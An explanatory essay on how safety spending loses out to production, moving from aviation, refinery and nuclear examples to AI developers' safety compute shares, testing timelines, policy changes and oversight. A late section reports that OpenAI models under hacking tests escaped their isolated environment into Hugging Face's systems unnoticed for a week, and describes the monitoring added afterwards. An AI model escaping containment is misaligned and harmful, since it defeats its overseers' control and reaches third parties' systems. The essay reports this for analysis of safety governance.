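The FAA responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report things that went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. That gives people a selfish reason to report a mistake that nobody else noticed.

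The oil and chemical industries got a comparable set of numbers after the Texas City explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, to help develop indicators of process safety, and the institute published them in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. They have four tiers:

- Tier 1 counts the most serious leaks and other releases of hazardous material.
- Tier 2 counts smaller releases.
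- Tier 3 counts occasions when a plant went outside its safe operating limits or a safety device had to act.
- Tier 4 covers routine work that keeps the plant safe, such as whether inspections are overdue.

The start-ups at Texas City in which operators filled the tower above the range of its gauge would probably have counted as Tier 3 events. Managers could have watched the Tier 3 count grow for five years while the injury rate fell.

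A count like this could make the standby crew much easier to defend. Suppose the cooling system fails twice a year and the crew takes over each time. Instead of ten years with no accidents, the manager sees 20 call-outs. If 1 in 400 of those failures would have led to a $300 million accident without the crew, the crew's yearly benefit is

2 × 1/400 × $300 million = $1.5 million.

The log gives only the first number. Somebody still has to work out how each failure could have ended, and people tend to see a harmless near miss as a success.

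The counts also depend on how willing people are to report. If one plant has 100 near misses a year and reports 80, while another has 200 and reports 20, the safer plant appears to have four times as many. For the same reason, nobody can use the voluntary reports NASA collects to calculate how often a particular mistake happens.

Low incident counts can be badly misleading. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 that found a correlation of −0.82 between incident rates and fatality rates, so fewer reported incidents went with more deaths. They also cite a finding that airline passengers faced a higher risk of death when their airline reported fewer incidents. The Macondo blowout, which killed 11 people, came after six supposedly incident-free years.

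Dekker and Pitzer conclude that there is little or no empirical support for the idea that incidents and fatal accidents share the same causes. That goes too far, because if dangerous workplaces hide their minor incidents, the causes might be the same and the reports wrong. Either way, it would be a mistake to pay managers for a low incident count, because they can lower it most easily by discouraging people from reporting.

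### Charging for risk in advance

An insurer can turn a rare loss into a yearly bill. If a policy covered the full $300 million and the insurer knew the plant's risks, cutting the crew would raise the fair premium from $1.5 million to $3 million. The manager would then weigh a certain saving of $1 million against a certain extra cost of $1.5 million in the same year's accounts, and none of Reason's asymmetries would favour the cut. But the cut would still pay if the policy covered only $120 million.

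The insurer also has to know that the crew has gone and how much that matters. It can't learn this from the plant's accidents any better than the manager can. American nuclear insurers rely partly on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island.

The National Commission described how INPO worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people, including staff on loan from other companies, inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and told them every site's grade, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. About 40% of the grades were 1s. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late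 1980s.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer for the industry, looks at these grades and charges top-rated sites less. It requires plant owners to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight, and no owner had ever left INPO. After heavy losses, NEIL can also charge each member ten times its annual premium, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. It has never had to, but the possibility gives every owner a financial reason to care how the worst-run plant in the country is managed.

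This system gives chief executives a regular safety score that their peers can see. The comparison with peers may matter as much as the premium. The system can still work slowly. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. The owner's leaders lost their jobs only in 1988, after the plant had shut down.

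The premiums also leave out much of the harm. NEIL insures owners against damage at their own sites and interruptions to their power supply, while a separate system covers harm to the public. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, part of an insurance pool of more than $16 billion. That total is also the legal limit on liability, so no owner pays a premium for harm beyond it.

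Industry bodies do worse without a strong regulator behind them. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". A regulator can also set a legal minimum reserve, as aviation authorities do for spare fuel, which takes that margin out of the budget contest.

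### Protection that pays for itself

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time. By 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). For a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour, a rise from 60% to 90% means about 110 more days of operation and $105 million more in sales each year. The 2010 budget of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. If INPO caused even 1% of the improvement, the sales from that share would about cover its cost per reactor.

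It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves. Every American operator belonged to it, so there is no comparison group. The government regulator also changed its approach after the accident, and reactors later gained owners with more experience. Running more of the time doesn't prove that a plant is safer, since a plant whose operators ignore alarms also shuts down less often. However, Hausman found that safety did not worsen when reactors changed owners and generated more electricity, which makes ignored alarms a less likely explanation for the later years.

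People on both sides of the budget contest support protection that raises output, as they did at BP's refinery in Lima. This may also be the best kind of protection. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), argue that backups and added protection systems are among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Removing a hazard usually works better and costs less. They point out that Challenger's second O-ring failed along with the first, and that its presence had made people more willing to launch.

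If Leveson and colleagues are right, some reserves lose budget contests because engineers have found something better. The researchers cite an earlier book by Leveson for their cost comparison and give no figures. Removing a hazard is also much easier during design than in a working plant.

A manager could also offset some of the standby crew's cost by giving them maintenance work between call-outs. If that work is worth $600,000 a year, the crew's net cost falls to $400,000 and production managers have a reason to keep them. But the more production depends on the crew for this work, the less available they are for emergencies. When the cooling system fails, they may be in the middle of repairing a pump at the far end of the site.

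### Safety clutter

Some safety spending buys little or no safety. In 2018, Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026), in *Safety clutter*, summarise the three ways Rae and colleagues thought it builds up: companies duplicate a safety activity, extend it to people who don't need it, or specify it in so much detail that a simple practice becomes bureaucratic.

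Rae and colleagues also described two asymmetries that are nearly the reverse of Reason's. Safety tasks are easier to add than to remove, and incidents often prompt companies to add tasks, while few occasions prompt anyone to review the old ones. On this view, the swing toward protection after each accident adds tasks that stay in place, so the safety budget grows without making anyone safer.

The most careful test was of the "Take 5", a short checklist of hazards and precautions that workers in many industries fill in before starting a job. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) studied one large construction project while its managers enforced the cards, made them optional, banned them and made them optional again. Workers completed an average of 101 cards a day under enforcement and about ten when the cards were optional. At five minutes each, 101 cards take more than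 eight hours, about one person's working day.

The researchers never saw a worker change plans because of a card. Many workers filled in their cards before reaching the site, and some after finishing the job. When asked, workers said the cards might help other people or other tasks, but none said a card was helping them at the time. Workers doing riskier jobs gave the same answer.

The study covered one site, and the researchers watched how people worked rather than counting injuries. If five minutes of a worker's time costs $5 and a serious injury costs $500,000, a card covers its cost even if it prevents only one injury per 100,000 cards, an effect too small for a trial of this size to detect. Watching people work can provide evidence that accident records can't, such as whether they complete the card before seeing the site, when it can't warn them about a hazard there.

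The cards leave a record that managers can show to an auditor or an investigator. The researchers suspect that companies keep them for this reason, since the record may reduce anxiety now and deflect blame later. If so, the cards survive because they are visible whether or not they prevent anything, and a standby crew is vulnerable because it leaves no comparable record. A company could easily collect more paperwork each year while it cuts its reserves, and its managers could believe that they were spending more on safety. In 2008, two years before the Macondo blowout, BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively.

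For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, unions, regulators and other bodies. One described safety plans of 60 to 90 pages that nobody read, so companies had added Take 5 cards to cover the same hazards. Another described a company that tracked its vehicles live but still made drivers fill in a journey form. Removing such work could make a site safer, because supervisors would have more time to check the precautions that matter.

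There is much less evidence about what happens after companies remove safety clutter. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that removing clutter raised productivity in one water company's pipe renewal work, but that work was routine and highly repetitive. Raheemy and colleagues say more evidence is needed to show that clutter leads to serious injuries, and warn that careless cuts could weaken real protection. They classify much clutter as useful activity that a company has designed or carried out badly, so companies may do better to improve it than drop it.

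It can also be hard to tell clutter from a reserve. In the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?*, Rae says that if two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary. That is reasonable for two forms that collect the same information, but the mill's second feedwater pump performs the same function as the first so that it can take over if the first fails.

### When a reserve is too large

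American transport regulators judge whether a safety rule costs too much by valuing each death prevented at about $13 million, so a rule that costs $130 million a year would have to prevent about ten deaths a year to justify its cost by lives saved alone. British law favours protection more strongly, requiring employers to reduce risks until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The mill's finance director, who thinks the $100,000 pump prevents only $50,000 of harm a year, could scrap it under a plain cost-benefit test but probably not under the British one.

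Both tests require people to state openly how much they think the protection lowers the risk. But for a rare accident, the result can depend almost entirely on whose estimate the regulator accepts.

To show that its standby crew is too large a reserve, a company could start with the crew's call-outs. The crew costs $1 million a year and an accident would cost $300 million, so cutting it makes sense only if the crew lowers the yearly chance of an accident by less than 1 in 300. With two call-outs a year, this means that fewer than 1 in 600 call-outs would lead to an accident without the crew. By the rule of three, operators would have to handle about 1,800 cooling failures safely on their own to support that claim.

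One plant would take 900 years to have 1,800 real failures, but operators could practise on a simulator and complete 1,800 drills in about nine months, at ten per working day. If an accident would do only $30 million of harm, 180 drills would be enough. The simulator covers only failures that its designers thought of, and operators in a drill know that something is about to go wrong, so good results would justify a cautious trial rather than an immediate cut. The company could first withdraw the crew from day shifts, when more people are on site, and decide in advance under what conditions it would bring them back. The FAA took a similar approach with twin-engine airliners.

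Someone who doesn't share in the savings should judge the results. A low number of call-outs would not be enough to show that the plant can do without a crew, because a crew it needs only once a century is worth $3 million a year if that call-out prevents a $300 million accident.

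## What AI developers spend on safety

Cohn and Wardlaw could only infer safety cuts from injury records. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models, can measure their safety spending more directly. Much of their research runs on computing power, or *compute*, and they can log which project used each chip and for how long. A developer's *safety compute* is the share of its compute that it uses for what it defines as safety work. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published such a figure.

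### Anthropic's 6%

The figure appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic reported on compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

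Between 13 and 20 July 2026, safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic called this a conservative estimate because it excluded work that advanced both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which screen for misuse of its models.

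The company also cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor measure of its overall effort. Suppose a developer has 24 safety researchers and 76 capability researchers, who work on making models more capable, and each capability researcher uses five times as much compute as a safety researcher. Safety then takes about 6% of the compute, although 24% of the researchers work on it.

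However, safety researchers might also use a small share of compute because they can't get more. To find out, outsiders would need to know how much compute safety teams requested and how much they received.

One week is also a short sample. If safety research uses 6 of every 100 chips and a training run using another 40 finishes, safety's share of the chips in use rises to 10% until another project takes the idle ones, even though the amount of safety research hasn't changed.

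Reports of the disclosure disagree about a second number. According to IT之家, safety took about 12% of the compute used for research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives 12% as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of all kinds. The two reports probably describe the same number, in which case one of them has misread it.

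Safety research took 6% of Anthropic's research compute and a smaller share of its total compute. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites company accounts in which serving paying customers made up at most 27% to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending. The rest went to research and other uses, including internal use. If research and development took 60% of the total, safety research took 3.6%.

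Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even a 3.6% share for safety would be about $360 million of that. If spending quadruples in a year, Anthropic could halve the safety share and still double the amount it spends on safety.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't seem to have published a comparable share, and there is no well-known one for Meta or xAI. OpenAI has said that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), but that figure doesn't show what share of its research goes to safety. Without a second company's figure, nobody can say whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

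### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI had made a much larger promise three years earlier. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years.

The words "to date" limit the promise to a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023. You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples every year. If its compute grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 1% after three. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise and still spent a smaller share on the problem in 2026 than Anthropic spent on safety research.

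The promise was also vague about which chips counted and when the team could use them. "Secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received. The team might have expected to use a fifth of the chips throughout the four years, while managers might have meant a fixed amount of computing, to be used at any time before July 2027. OpenAI published no schedule that would have settled this.

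The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Neither response included a figure for the compute the team had received.

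These accounts come mostly from people who had lost a budget contest, and researchers at an AI company nearly always want more chips than they get. It would help to know how often OpenAI refused its capability teams' requests for chips in the same months. But OpenAI had promised this team a specific amount, and it could have responded to the reports by publishing how much the team used.

Even with the pledge, the team had to compete for compute. Managers decided on each request, and any chip they refused the team was free for other work that day. An airliner's spare fuel is protected from this kind of budget contest because the law sets a minimum.

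### Staff, publications and grades

Since only one developer has published its safety share, people who want to compare companies have to use other yardsticks.

Counting safety researchers would avoid a problem with comparing compute, which is that safety research needs less of it. But each company decides who counts as a safety researcher, so a company can appear to have hired more of them by moving its content-filter engineers into the safety department. A company can also employ safety researchers without giving them the means to do their work, as the Superalignment team shows.

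Job postings are easier for outsiders to collect, but they reflect turnover as well as growth. A company that loses and replaces 20 of its 100 safety researchers every year will advertise 20 jobs, while a company that expands its team from 20 to 30 and loses nobody will advertise 10. Counting postings would suggest that the first company is adding twice as many safety researchers as the second, though its team isn't growing.

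Publications are easy to count. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used an AI model to classify each title as about safety or not, then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised him, given the company's reputation.

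Finke acknowledged that the method counts a short blog post and a major paper equally, and he suspected that Anthropic's capability staff might simply have begun to publish more. Readers of his cross-posted version pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate website he hadn't searched. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its main language models, which lowers its safety share.

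The most serious objection to estimating safety's share of research by counting papers was that developers rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. If a developer had 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and published half of its safety projects and 5% of its capability projects, it would release 50 safety papers and 45 capability papers. Safety would seem to make up 53% of its research when the true share was 10%. If the developer became more secretive about capabilities, the apparent share would rise further.

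The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices instead. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. They graded six areas, including "existential safety", which includes a company's strategy for the most extreme risks and its technical safety research.

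| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |

The index's grades draw on much more evidence than a count of titles does, and it found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. But none of its 37 indicators measures a company's spending, compute or number of safety staff. Some of the practices the experts graded cost very little, such as publishing the standing instructions a company gives its model. Others, such as a company's military work, have little to do with its safety budget.

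The index also favours companies that disclose more. The reviewers relied on public documents and a survey, and one indicator gives credit for answering the survey, which Meta did and xAI did not. A secretive company could therefore score badly even if it spent heavily on safety, while another could improve its grade by writing better documents. The Take 5 cards appealed to managers on the construction site because of the same weakness.

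Anthropic's share of safety publications fell in Finke's trends, but the company had the highest grades in the index. Both could be accurate, because a company can publish proportionally less about safety and still have better practices than its rivals.

### What counts as safety work

All of these measures depend on what counts as safety work and what counts as product development. After a model has learned from text, its developer usually trains it further to follow instructions. People or other models rate its answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. This makes the model less likely to help someone build a bomb and more likely to write the spreadsheet formula a customer asked for. The developer could record the cost under safety or under sales, much as the mill's accountant could with a control system that steadies the boiler and improves the paper.

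A developer's safety share can depend heavily on how it counts work that serves both safety and capability. For example, a developer might spend 6% of its research compute on work that serves only safety, 20% on work that serves both and 74% on work that serves only capability. Its safety share is then 6% if it counts none of the mixed work, 16% if it counts half and 26% if it counts all of it.

Like Anthropic, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen use a strict definition in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies use for capability research, and they count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Such a limit would give companies a strong incentive to relabel their capability projects as safety.

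Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer a strict definition because they consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI progress than to include some that doesn't. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capability work, which would prevent disputes about what counts. They reject it partly because it would stop companies from using their remaining compute to improve safety. They accept that any other boundary will be fuzzy, but think small projects matter little because those projects use so little compute.

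A strict definition of safety spending also suits the question of whether protection loses budget contests. Training a model to follow instructions helps sell the product, so production managers will support it, just as a reactor's owner wants to repair a pump whose failure would stop the plant. Research that only reduces the chance of a catastrophe lacks this support, and Anthropic counted roughly this kind of work.

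A strict count of safety spending can miss the best protection. Leveson and colleagues argued that removing a hazard during design usually works better than adding safety devices later. If that holds for AI, the most valuable safety work might be training a model well, and a strict count would leave out nearly all of that work. A developer that found a training method that made its models both safer and more useful could then report spending a smaller share of its budget on safety.

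Whatever the definition, somebody has to check that a company applies it honestly. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its measurements. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Eli Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would also have to make sure that the companies had no undisclosed chips.

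Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, which the company would draw at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. By the rule of three, if all 30 are correctly labelled, readers can be fairly confident that no more than about 10% of the compute reported as outside capability research is mislabelled. That is accurate enough to expose wholesale relabelling, provided the descriptions are honest and readers can recognise capability research.

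### Proposals for a minimum share

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the proposed third is a share of the whole budget, including salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic's definition of safety research. If a developer spends $8 billion on research compute and $2 billion on research staff, and safety takes 6% of the compute spending and 30% of the staff spending, then safety takes about 11% of the total.

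Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for other research, including safety. In their summary (2026), reallocation cuts capability research to 19% and raises other research to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers.

At the invented company, the share of research compute used for work outside capabilities rises from about 6% to about 37%, slightly above the third that Bengio and colleagues asked for. The compute for that work doesn't quite triple, and most of the change in the share comes from the cut to capability research. A rule that sets only a minimum share lets a company comply either by doing more safety research or by doing less of everything else.

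To work out what the share *should* be, a developer would have to know how much harm it would prevent by moving one more chip to safety research. This is the AI equivalent of *d*, the reduction in risk from a pump that the mill's engineer and finance director couldn't agree on.

### Gan's model of who should give up the compute

A developer that uses more compute for safety has to take that compute from customers or from capability research. Gan built a mathematical model to find out which choice hurts customers less for the same reduction in risk.

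The model covers one developer during a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The chance of a catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI, is 75%. Gan took that number from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tried 25%.

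Each use of compute has diminishing returns. The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share slows it by about 30%. Because total compute keeps growing, this delays the end of the takeoff period only from month 18 to about month 22. Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something simply by studying the models it already runs. The speed of safety learning, compared with its speed at a 5% share, is

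½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%).

Raising the share from 5% to 20% would therefore make learning only 1.5 times as fast.

Safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so it is worth more if the developer acquires it early. The danger itself comes partly from the time that models spend in use at each level of capability and partly from each advance to a new level. Gan adds it up over the takeoff period to get a total hazard, *H*, and the chance of a catastrophe is

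1 − e^(−*H*).

A regulator chooses how to divide the compute so that *H* is as small as possible. It can take only a limited amount of service away from customers, and it can't delay any milestone by more than 12 months, in case a rival catches up. In the main version, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff period. If all the extra safety compute comes from their share at a constant rate, that share falls from 45% to about 35% and the safety share rises from 5% to nearly 15%. Safety learning then speeds up by about 36% under Gan's formula.

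Taking compute from capability research instead also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. At the 15% safety share, the next unit of compute moved to safety removes 25% more hazard if it comes from capability research. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the takeoff period ends.

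Whether customers or capability research are the better source of compute for safety depends on how much of the freed compute customers could later use. Compute taken from customers removes 0.084 units of hazard for each unit of service they lose. Compute taken from capability research removes 0.062 units if customers could later use everything it frees, and 0.111 if they could use none of it. The two sources remove the same amount of hazard per unit of lost service if customers end up with 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period.

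The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. If that share is more than about 64%, cutting capability research causes less delay, and it becomes the cheaper source of compute even if customers could use everything it frees. Gan notes that, according to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would favour taking compute from capability research. However, some of that spending may not have gone to capability research, so its share could still be below 64%.

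Larger cuts to customers' service also strengthen the case for cutting capability research instead, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. If customers can lose 34.5% of their service, cutting capability research does less harm whatever happens after the takeoff period.

With the 11.5% limit, the developer can lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the less dangerous version, by taking compute only from customers and using more of it for safety early on. This removes nearly half of the total hazard in both versions. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research would lower the chance by less than one more percentage point.

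Gan presents these as consequences of the assumptions, not as forecasts. The large reductions depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan set using a judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If researchers learned much less in a year than that implies, extra compute would help much less. The model also assumes that all the danger ends with the takeoff period.

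The model can't show that 15% is the right share either, because that figure follows from the 11.5% limit on lost service, which Gan chose. It shows what a regulator could achieve for a given loss of service if it could see how the developer used every chip and enforce the division of compute. The model gives the developer no aims of its own, so the developer never resists giving up compute.

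## Whether the same asymmetry holds at AI developers

The developer in Gan's model gives up compute whenever a regulator asks for it, but a real developer faces pressure from customers, competitors and investors to keep it. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025 provide some evidence on whether Reason's differences in certainty, timing and visibility hold there too, though much of it comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed insiders.

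### Less time for testing

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for these tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

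Suppose ten testers are looking for a dangerous behaviour that would take one tester an average of 500 working days to find. They have about a 10% chance of finding it in one five-day week, and about a 92% chance in 25 weeks. If the company tests for only one week, everyone there can see that the model came out 24 weeks earlier, but not the behaviour the testers missed, which customers may not run into for months.

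This budget contest was over time, and money could have resolved only part of it. OpenAI could have hired 250 testers for a week, but they would all have been new to the model. Automated tests might also do in an afternoon what used to take weeks, so a shorter testing period isn't necessarily worse. It would help to know what the GPT-4 testers found in each of their six months. If they found nothing new in the last three, OpenAI had good reason to drop those months.

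### OpenAI's safety teams

In July 2026 OpenAI told staff that its safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

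The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, but the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff in different teams now handle biological and cyber risks separately, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

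None of this shows that safety work lost staff or compute. Safety researchers who work closely with the people training a model may even find it easier to remove hazards early, which Leveson and colleagues consider the best kind of protection. But a leader responsible for both research and safety can settle a budget contest between the two without anyone else hearing about it. Splitting the work by subject could also recreate the problem of the paper mill's four departments, unless Jain or somebody else adds up the risks.

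### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's experience shows that a precaution is hard to defend when nobody can say how much harm it would prevent. The company's original safety policy, from 2023, set levels of dangerous capability and the protection each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put that protection in place in time.

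Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

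Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on a political climate hostile to regulation and the ambiguity of its own evidence. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

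A manager at Anthropic could therefore estimate what a three-month pause would cost in sales, but would struggle to estimate how much harm it would prevent. Reason described this difference in certainty, and it is worse here than at the paper mill, where the engineer can spend ten years collecting evidence about the same boiler.

The old policy did protect some spending. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous material, and says it could afford the safeguards required so far. It changed the policy before reaching the levels where the requirements would be hardest to meet, citing a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Revising the policy may have been sensible, since a promise that nobody can keep offers no protection. But a company that gives up protection once it becomes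 expensive would have behaved in much the same way.

Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress instead of making binding commitments. The company hopes this will help with work that is hard to prioritise because it "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Companies seldom describe the conflict between production and protection so openly in their own policies. Public goals make missed safety work easier to see, but Anthropic can change them. The changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

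### The breach in July and the slowdown in August

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI learned of this only a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

A second warning came from a test of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By OpenAI's definition, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

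On 18 August 2026, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
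|---|---|
| July | Models under test breach Hugging Face, and a two-week training pause follows |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out critical hacking ability in Astra |
| 18 August | It announces new monitoring and says its largest run is on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 3 September | It releases Astra |
| September | Another research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training again |
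| 1 October | It resumes training |

The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. If OpenAI monitors work that uses 30 of every 100 chips, it needs about six more chips. Constantin reported that OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for this. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, by contrast, the models' activity went unnoticed for a week.

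Money seems to have been a smaller problem than time. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the breach probably took $4 million to $15 million of compute. Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on compute that summer, so even $15 million would have covered less than four hours. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but work on customer products continued.

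Reason expected safety feedback to become compelling after a major accident, and OpenAI's response to the breach fits that. Its response to Astra fits less well, because nobody had been hurt and the evidence came from a test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required protection during development once a model reached the critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The breach and the test result came only weeks apart, so we can't tell whether the test and the rule would have been enough to delay Astra without the breach.

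Before July, OpenAI also had much of the protection it needed. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the breach. It had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which left out some training and testing. Cost may have influenced that choice, since monitoring everything would have been expensive, but OpenAI has not said so. It may instead have misjudged which work was dangerous, a mistake that a well-funded company can also make.

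### Whether the spending has lasted

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company restarted its largest run three weeks after the warning about Astra and released the model six days later. OpenAI slowed down to install protection, so resuming quickly afterwards doesn't by itself mean that safety lost to production. That depends on whether the new protection was good enough.

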